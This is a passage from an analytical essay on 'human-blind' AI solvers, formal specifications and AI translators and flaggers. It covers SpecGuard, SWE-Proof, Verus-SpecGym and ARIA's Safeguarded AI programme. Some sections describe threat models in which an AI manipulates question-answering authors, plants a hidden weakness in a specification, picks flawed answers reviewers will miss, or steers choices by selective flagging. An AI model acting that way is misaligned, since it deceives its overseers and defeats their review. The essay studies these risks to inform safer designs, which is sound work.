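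The system in *Interactive Program Synthesis* (2017) uses a ranking of programs to choose its questions, favouring those for which every possible answer leads to a highly ranked alternative. When it is not confident that a question would help, it stops asking and accepts its top-ranked program. In both systems, the designers have already guessed which differences users are likely to care about.

### Which differences matter

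The main difficulty with asking is guessing which differences matter, because most specifications permit many answers that differ in ways nobody cares about. If a customer list contains 50 pairs of people with the same surname, a specification to sort only by surname allows $2^{50}$ orders, or about a thousand trillion. The test for ambiguity would correctly report that the task is underdetermined. Halving the possible orders with each question would then take 50 questions, which would all be pointless if the author doesn't care about ties. Mathematics has the same problem, since a theorem usually has many proofs and a mathematician may be happy with any of them.

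Ignoring ambiguities that have no consequences reduces the number of questions. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (Dang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to the standards that tell 5G network equipment how to communicate. These standards define the format of each message formally but describe in prose what the receiver should do with it, so a valid message can arrive in a situation that the prose does not settle. The paper treats the equipment as *state machines*, which move from one state to another as messages arrive. A case is underspecified if the standard gives no next state or allows more than one. It is worth reporting only if the equipment can get into that situation and the possible readings lead to visibly different behaviour.

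The tool SpecLens uses this scheme to guide a language model through a standard. On 36 procedures from six protocols, it produced 197 findings, and experts accepted 185 of them. Sixty findings led to different behaviour in two independently written implementations. For example, when a command to release several sessions included one out-of-date session identifier, one implementation released a single session, while the other cut the device off entirely.

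Neither condition requires a model of the standard's authors. They work well for 5G because equipment from different manufacturers has to cooperate, so a visible difference in behaviour is likely to be a problem. The order of two customers called Smith is also visible, but it usually doesn't matter. Even 5G standards sometimes leave manufacturers free to choose. When Dang and colleagues gave whole standards to frontier models without the state-machine scheme, fewer than half of the findings held up on inspection, and in a third the models had mistaken deliberate freedom for a fault. Stronger models searched more widely but were no more selective about what they reported.

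A solver that cannot tell which differences matter may have to ask about far too many. Arbital's page on task-directed AI lists being able to query the user as an advantage of such systems, provided that they recognise when something is ambiguous. In the comments, Christiano objected that consulting a person on every medium- or long-term decision would quickly become impractical. The number of queries could grow exponentially, because the person might need help from other AI systems to answer, and those systems would have to ask questions too. Christiano's alternative was an AI that asks only occasionally and otherwise predicts what the person would have answered, which requires a model of the author.

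### Looking for wrong answers that pass

A solver could also look for answers that meet the specification but are clearly wrong. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to check formal specifications for 500 real software issues. One issue concerned a plot that cut off part of a histogram. The specification requires the plot's bounding box to contain every point and each side of the box to touch a point. Without the second requirement, a program could return an enormous box and still meet the specification.

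To catch such omissions, AI auditors try to write incorrect programs that a verifier will still accept. A simpler, mechanical check changes one operator at a time in a correct program and confirms that the verifier rejects the altered versions. Both checks depend on knowing what a correct program does, and this was known because each issue already had an accepted repair.

Ma and colleagues also audited ordinary test suites. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote repairs that passed the hidden tests for 85.0% of the issues. The auditors then looked for new tests that the accepted repair would pass but the model's repair would fail, and the pass rate fell to 58.2%.

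When the model wrote the specifications itself, the auditors found that, averaged over three verification systems, only 3.9% of the specifications let a faulty program through on the functions they covered, but 42.5% did not cover all the behaviour that the issue required. A solver that checked each function in a specification for a second possible behaviour would therefore miss most of these omissions, because the functions concerned are not in the specification.

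In *When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence*, Agrawal (2026) measured how easily language models find wrong programs that pass formal verification. The study used Verus, which checks Rust programs against a *contract*, a list of conditions on their inputs and outputs. Agrawal weakened the contracts for 12 tasks by removing or relaxing one condition in each. Models from four families then tried to write programs that met the weakened contract but did the task wrong. To count, a program also had to fail the original contract and give a wrong result on at least one official test.

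Models succeeded in 85 of 144 runs when they made three independent attempts, but in only 39 when they received feedback from the compiler, the verifier and the tests after each attempt. They succeeded in 71 when the sequence of prompts was the same but the feedback was blank, so the content of the feedback accounts for most of the difference. Agrawal's explanation is that models normally use such feedback to fix the program, which destroys the evidence that the contract is too weak. The effect did not appear in the available tests with two other verification languages, Dafny and Lean. If the explanation is right, a literal solver might be better at this job, since it doesn't tend to make programs do what people want.

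Agrawal also had Claude Sonnet 5 write 48 programs for weakened contracts without asking for wrong ones. Verus accepted 42, but only 14 still passed after Agrawal restored the missing conditions. When the contracts were first repaired using a wrong program found without feedback, up to 39 of 48 attempts succeeded, compared with 44 for the original contracts. One wrong answer can therefore show where a contract needs repair, as with a penalty default. But Agrawal knew the missing conditions in advance. On a new task, a solver that finds a surprising program that passes would need the author to say whether it is wrong.

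### When a description and its tests disagree

Software tasks often express the author's wishes in both a written description and a set of tests. If the two conflict, no program can satisfy both, and a solver can report this before starting work. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) tried to detect such conflicts in 349 tasks based on real software issues, after changing the tests to contradict the descriptions. A language model reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes a formal specification in Lean. The same model separately translates the tests into Lean and then connects the two translations. Lean then checks whether the specified behaviour fails any of the tests.

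In six runs over all the tasks, SpecGuard correctly detected 1,301 of 2,094 conflicts, or 62%. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, it wrongly reported no conflict in 8.1% of cases and was inconclusive in 34.9%. When the same model simply judged whether each task was consistent, by majority vote over five attempts, it missed 39.8% of the conflicts and gave no inconclusive verdicts.

SpecGuard proved a conflict in 55.0% of runs when the issue mentioned the disputed behaviour and in 32.0% when it did not. In 51 of the 349 tasks, the altered test concerned behaviour that the issue never specified. Biyani and Dvijotham say that "inconclusive" is the right verdict for these, because the description doesn't determine what should happen. When SpecGuard proved a conflict over unmentioned behaviour, the model must have filled in what was missing, either from the existing code or from assumptions about what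 programmers expect, so the Lean proof is rigorous but rests on a charitable reading. In a manual check of 60 formal translations behind such proofs of conflict, 52 were faithful to the task.

If GPT-5.6 Sol's users stopped to ask the author only about tasks with a detected conflict, they would catch 57% of the faulty tasks and hold up 6% of the sound ones. If they also asked about the inconclusive tasks, they would catch about 92% of the faulty tasks but hold up about 24% of the sound ones. SpecGuard did less well on 22 real conflicts from recent software projects, where it detected nine, missed one and was inconclusive on 12.

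### What a human-blind solver could use

Most of these methods combine a formal check, which needs no information about people, with a language model trained on human text.

| Method | What the formal part does | What relies on human language |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguishing inputs (Jha and colleagues) | Finds the programs and the inputs on which they differ | Nothing |
| Socrates (Barnaby and colleagues) | Chooses a question from the designers' properties | GPT-4o puts the question into words |
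| SpecLens (Dang and colleagues) | Compares the outcomes of different readings | A model reads the standard and looks for omissions |
| SWE-Proof (Ma and colleagues) | Verifies programs and tests small alterations | Models write specifications and look for wrong programs |
| Weakened contracts (Agrawal) | Verifies and runs the programs | Models invent the wrong programs |
| SpecGuard (Biyani and Dvijotham) | Checks for a contradiction | A model reads the description and translates the tests |

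Only the method of distinguishing inputs is human-blind without modification. Socrates comes close, since fixed templates could probably replace GPT-4o for the tasks that don't involve photos. An ordinary program search could also replace the models in Agrawal's experiment if the programs were short enough, because the verifier and the tests determine which programs qualify.

SpecLens and SpecGuard both need a reader that can understand prose. A human-blind solver is given only the formal statement, so it cannot check whether that statement matches the informal description. That check would have to happen while someone is writing the specification.

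### What the author has to do

Asking works only if the author answers correctly. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) assumes that the oracle answers every query correctly. The method in *Synthesizing Queries via Interactive Sketching* (2019) is guaranteed to find the intended program after a reasonable number of questions only if the user provides a valid initial outline and makes no mistakes.

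Barnaby and colleagues gave 18 computer science students descriptions of programming tasks and had them answer questions as if the tasks were their own. When asked for the output for a particular input, the students were right only 64.1% of the time. They answered 88.5% of Socrates's multiple-choice questions correctly, in about the same time. If mistakes are independent, the chance of answering five questions in a row correctly is about 11% at the lower rate and 54% at the higher one. A single wrong answer can permanently eliminate the intended program, so asking one well-chosen question is safer and quicker than asking several. Socrates found the intended program in all 157 of its benchmark tasks, but those tests used a simulated user who was always right. Authors may answer more accurately than the students did, since they know their own tasks better.

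An author can't answer every question. The physicists who wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms could not have said which of two plausible arrangements was correct, because that was what they were trying to find out. Even in the sorting task, asking for the right output for [3,1,2] means asking the author to sort the list. That is worthwhile if the solver is learning a program that will sort thousands of other lists, but not if this is the only one. Authors can answer questions about conditions without knowing the solution. The physicists could easily have said whether two atoms may occupy the same point.

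An author may also have no view until the solver asks. Someone who has never thought about how to order people with the same surname might choose whichever order the solver mentions first, so the question would create a preference rather than reveal one. Arbital lists manipulation of the user among the standard problems with querying. A solver that chooses questions only by how well they divide its candidates has no reason to push the author towards a particular answer, but training that rewarded it for finishing quickly or winning approval could give it a reason to.

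The answers contain information about the author, up to one bit for each yes-or-no question. This is harmless in a single task, but a solver that remembered its conversations with thousands of authors could build an author model. Its designers could make it forget each conversation when the task ends, though it would then ask the same questions again. For common questions, they could publish a default instead.

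## Interpreting the task outside a human-blind solver

If a solver cannot interpret its own tasks, somebody else has to, and the fourth premise of the dilemma is that this always sacrifices either usefulness or safety. *Thoughts on Human Models* argues that preserving safety requires useful tasks to be turned, "solely by humans or by systems that do not model humans", into well-specified tasks that do not depend on people. Kumar and Garrabrant add that it is hard to see how a machine could do this without modelling people. For now, this means that people must write the specifications.

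Suppose a city wants a human-blind solver to design its transit network. Its engineers could write the whole specification themselves, or they could explain what they want to an AI translator that models people and let it write the specification. A third option is for the engineers to write the specification and use a *flagger*, an AI that models people and looks for mistakes in the specification or in the solver's answers, but writes nothing that the solver receives. The translator plainly breaks Kumar and Garrabrant's condition, while the flagger arguably does not.

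| Who interprets the task | What the solver receives | Who could mislead whom |
|---|---|---|
| Human authors | Their specification | The authors could mislead themselves by leaving something out |
| AI translator | A specification that may contain what the translator knows about people | The translator could mislead the people who approve its specification |
| Human authors with an AI flagger | Their specification, and any flags that somebody passes on | The flagger could mislead the authors by staying silent or raising false alarms |

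### When people write the specification

People often get even short specifications wrong. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems. Each problem has an English description and a human-written reference specification in Lean. The AI system being tested writes its own specification from the English and proves it equivalent to the reference. It then writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference.

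Sosso and colleagues ran agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 on every problem and had them report any reference that seemed wrong. The audit found errors in 80 of the 161 references. CLEVER's creators reviewed each finding and accepted them all.

In 48 of the 80 faulty references, the author had used Lean incorrectly. The most common mistake was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". For example, a function might have to return an even number whenever its input is positive. If the specification says that the input is positive *and* the output is even, no program can satisfy it for an input of −1. A blind solver would report that the task is impossible, which would waste time but not mislead anyone. In most of the other references, the author had misinterpreted the English.

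References that are too weak are more worrying, because a solver can satisfy them. When the agents had to write programs for the references, their complaints exposed only about half of the flawed ones. For most of the rest, they produced a program and a valid proof that it met the reference. Claude did this for 34 problems. Such a program may still do what the author wanted, but the proof is not evidence that it does. An earlier mechanical check, which tried specifications on many generated inputs, had also missed most of the flaws. Sosso and colleagues report that it flagged only 18 of the 161 problems.

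Careful review seems to help, since the audit of *Formal Conjectures* found far fewer faults (14 in 100 statements). But specifying a transit network takes far more conditions than specifying a small function. If a specification has 500 conditions and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all are right is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%.

### How well machines write specifications

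*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on translating 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, from English into specifications for Verus, a checker for Rust programs. Each specification has two conditions. One defines which inputs are valid, and the other defines which outputs are correct for a valid input. Hidden tests check whether the specification accepts valid inputs and correct outputs and rejects invalid inputs and wrong outputs.

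Many of these tests came from *hacks*, inputs that contestants had devised to break each other's programs. Verus specifications are logical formulas that a computer cannot normally run, so Agarwal and colleagues extended Verus to turn them into code that accepts or rejects a given case. Each agent had up to $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem.

| Model | Accepted everything it should | Also rejected everything it should | Difference |
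|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% | 4.6 points |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% | 18.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% | 7.6 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% | 3.6 points |

Kimi K2.6 was the best of three open-weight models, which often wrote specifications that did not compile.

The last column counts specifications whose only fault was being too weak. Some accepted invalid inputs, which can leave a solver without an assumption it needs. Others accepted wrong outputs, the same kind of gap as in the sorting task. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with a request for the leftmost position of 20 in the list [10,20,20,20,30]. Counting from zero, the answer is 1. A specification that requires only that the position hold a 20 also allows 3, so Verus would certify a program that returns 3.

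The translators' main difficulty may have been writing formal conditions rather than understanding what people wanted. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems where each input had only one correct output and GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification. The same model wrote a correct Python program for 153 of them, so it could evidently work out what those tasks required but failed to state it formally. A better author model would not help much with such failures.

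In the Lean audit, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote valid specifications for 147 of the 161 problems (91%) on its first attempt, although people had produced sound references for only half of them. The same model succeeded on 51.1% of the Codeforces problems. Those problems are harder, and their hidden tests were probably a stricter standard than the audit's, where the agents themselves judged which specifications were valid and Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's work.

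Claude and the people also made different mistakes. Nearly all of Claude's were errors of meaning, usually a missing condition, while most of the people's were slips in Lean. Comparing a person's specification with a machine's is therefore a promising way to find faults in both.

For 13 problems, the disagreement came from ambiguity rather than a mistake. The English description allowed several defensible readings, and no agent chose the one in the reference. The readings usually differed over inputs at the edge of what the function should handle. Sosso and colleagues then had Claude write out every admissible reading of the problems it had not yet matched. Among the 80 problems with sound references, this raised the number of matches only from 61 to 65. Even a translator that reads English well may therefore have to ask the author which reading is right.

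### Which safety benefits survive a translator

A solver that cannot predict its reviewers is easier to audit, and it keeps this advantage if the translator's specification contains little information about them. A condition that every platform must be at least three metres wide gives the solver almost no such information. But if the engineers ask for a network that reassures the public, the translator might supply a formula that predicts which designs people find reassuring. The solver would then search for designs that score well on that formula, whether or not they are safe. The engineers could forbid conditions that predict approval, and checking a written specification for such conditions is much easier than checking what a solver has learned.

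The specification no longer gets an independent audit, because the translator may know which omissions its readers will miss. If the engineers keep rejecting specifications and asking for new ones, they also select for specifications that get past them. However, the specification is shorter than the network plan, and the engineers can test it on cases that the translator did not choose. The Codeforces hacks are such cases, and they exposed faults that the official tests missed.

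The solver is also still far from being able to manipulate anyone, but the translator is not. A blind solver will work on a harmful specification as readily as on a harmless one, so a translator with bad aims could use the solver's technical skill. The translator might specify signalling software with a weakness that only it knows about. Separating the two systems helps most if the translator writes a specification, people approve it, and the translator never sees the answer. If the translator can see each answer and revise the specification hundreds of times, the two systems together are searching for designs that suit the translator. The search then includes an author model, which is what Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to prevent.

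How much harm a bug can do depends on what the specification contains. A coding error that reverses a solver's objective produces a slow network if the solver was minimising travel times, but if it was minimising injuries, it now searches for the most dangerous network it can find. A human author could easily write the second objective too, since anyone who wants a safe network has to define harm somehow. A safer method is to state the acceptable injury rate as a limit and have a separate program check it. The dangerous network would fail that check, so the bug would do harm only if the solver could affect the world before the check.

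### An author model that only raises flags

As Yudkowsky suggests on Arbital, an author model may be less likely to fail if it only flags possible problems in plans that other methods have produced.

One reason to expect this is that a planner searches for designs its author model rates highly, so it tends to find the model's mistakes. Suppose the model wrongly gives its highest rating to one terrible design in a million. A planner that searches all million designs may well choose it. A flagger that inspects 100 designs, chosen without using the model's ratings, has about a one in 10,000 chance of inspecting it.

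The Lean audit shows how well models can flag faulty specifications. It eventually counted 81 problems as flawed, the 80 with faulty references and one with a faulty supporting definition. GPT-5.4 reported a faulty reference for 76 of the 81. It also wrongly reported one for 8 of the 80 sound problems, and 5 of those 8 were among the ambiguous problems. Removing every problem GPT-5.4 flagged would leave 5 flawed problems and 72 sound ones, reducing the flawed share from half to about 6%. Kimi K2.5 wrongly flagged only one sound problem but missed 19 flawed ones. The list of flaws came from Claude's runs, so these figures exclude any faults that Claude missed.

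A flagger is less reassuring when nearly every specification has something wrong with it. Let $f$ be the share of specifications that are flawed, $c$ the share of those that the flagger catches, and $w$ the share of sound ones that it wrongly flags. Among the specifications that pass, the flawed share is

$$\frac{f(1-c)}{f(1-c)+(1-f)(1-w)}.$$

With GPT-5.4's error rates and $f = 0.99$, about 87% of the specifications that pass are flawed. For a long specification, it is therefore better to have the flagger locate the fault so the authors can repair it than to discard flagged drafts and start again.

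Using the same model as both translator and flagger also seems unwise. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications in Verus-SpecGym, it approved 49 of 191 that the hidden tests had shown to be wrong.

A flagger can also gain more influence than its designers intended. If the solver offers 1,000 networks and the engineers discard whatever the flagger objects to, a flagger that objects to 999 has chosen the network they use. The advantage Yudkowsky describes therefore holds only if flags are rare or people investigate them. Passing flags straight to the solver would also teach it what people dislike. The engineers could instead turn each justified flag into a written condition, so the solver learns only that condition.

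### The Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that tries to separate specification from solving. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) described the programme's original goal, a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system control something like a power grid only within agreed safety limits.

Some AI systems would help experts turn ordinary language into a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of safety, and teams of people would audit the models. Others would train the controller and search for a proof that it met the specification. A simple program, itself formally verified, would then check the proof. One possible specification limits the probability that the controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing:

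$$P(\text{harm with the controller, but none if it does nothing}) \le \varepsilon.$$

This design is close to the arrangement with an AI translator, but no part of it is human-blind, because Dalrymple planned to adapt all the AI components from general frontier models. It relies instead on a proof checker, which nobody can flatter or persuade. Whether the solver understands people does not matter if the specification is right, but it may matter a great deal if the specification has a gap, because a solver that models people could pick the unwanted answer that reviewers are least likely to notice. The audit argument for blindness therefore applies to formally checked tasks mostly when the specification has gaps.

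ARIA has since changed the programme considerably. It stopped the machine learning part because frontier models had improved faster than expected, and many of the abilities a specialised team would have developed seemed likely to arrive soon anyway, Dalrymple explained in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the programme's revised thesis, the £18 million set aside for that work went to tools for mathematical modelling and verification. The thesis also says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

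Ammann now directs the programme, and Dalrymple is a technical advisor. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says ARIA dropped a planned funding call for physical systems such as grids and made cybersecurity the main application. The programme is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists some theory projects as active and others as closed, and says cybersecurity funding is open on a rolling basis.

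The revised programme still separates specifying from proving. Ammann argues that as AI takes over more of the proof search, people's trust increasingly depends on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people must audit both carefully. The programme is funding tools that help people state their goals and that expose edge cases and hidden assumptions. Ammann leaves open how much AI can help with this work, because that depends on how reliable and well aligned it is.

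### Whether blindness costs too much

Even if translators and flaggers work, a critic could ask why the solver should be blind. A translator that models people well enough to specify a transit network is already a capable system, with the dangers that modeling people brings. It could probably design the network too. Adding a blind solver makes the city safer only if the translator can be much less capable than the solver.

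A blind solver would also be hard to build. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that modelling people may be the best way to perform well on many tasks, because some human ways of thinking that developers want to copy may carry information about human preferences. ARIA gave up on specialised systems because general ones were catching up, even though ARIA's would have started from frontier models, which a blind solver could not do.

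Even a successful blind solver might not do much good. Kumar and Garrabrant ask how solving theorem proving or atomically precise manufacturing would lead to a better future. Giving people a superintelligent tool that does not encode their values would not obviously lead to a world that realises those values.

One reply is that some valuable tasks have short specifications and very long solutions. A compiler, for example, must produce machine code that behaves as the original program does, a requirement that does not mention people. Ammann's examples of useful verification include compilers, cryptographic libraries and the central parts of operating systems. In an earlier programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Verifying large systems has been hard because the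 effort of proving grows so quickly as systems get larger. A blind prover could reduce that effort, and people could write the specifications with only a modest translator, or without one.

This also partly answers the question about a better future. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now rely on internet connections instead of dedicated wires, and AI is enabling more people to carry out skilled attacks on them. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect such connections. A blind prover could help build one, and people with very different values would benefit from it.

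A proof from a general model is worth as much as a proof from a blind one, since the same program checks both, and general models are already good at finding proofs. The value of verified software is therefore not enough to justify building a blind solver. Developers would also need to fear what a general model might do besides proving the theorem, such as manipulating its operators or choosing an answer whose flaws they will miss. If they do, and if people can write the specification, the fourth premise is false for compilers and theorems, because a blind solver would be both useful and safer. The premise remains plausible for transit networks, because people would leave too much out of the specification, and a translator that could fill the gaps would need to understand people well.
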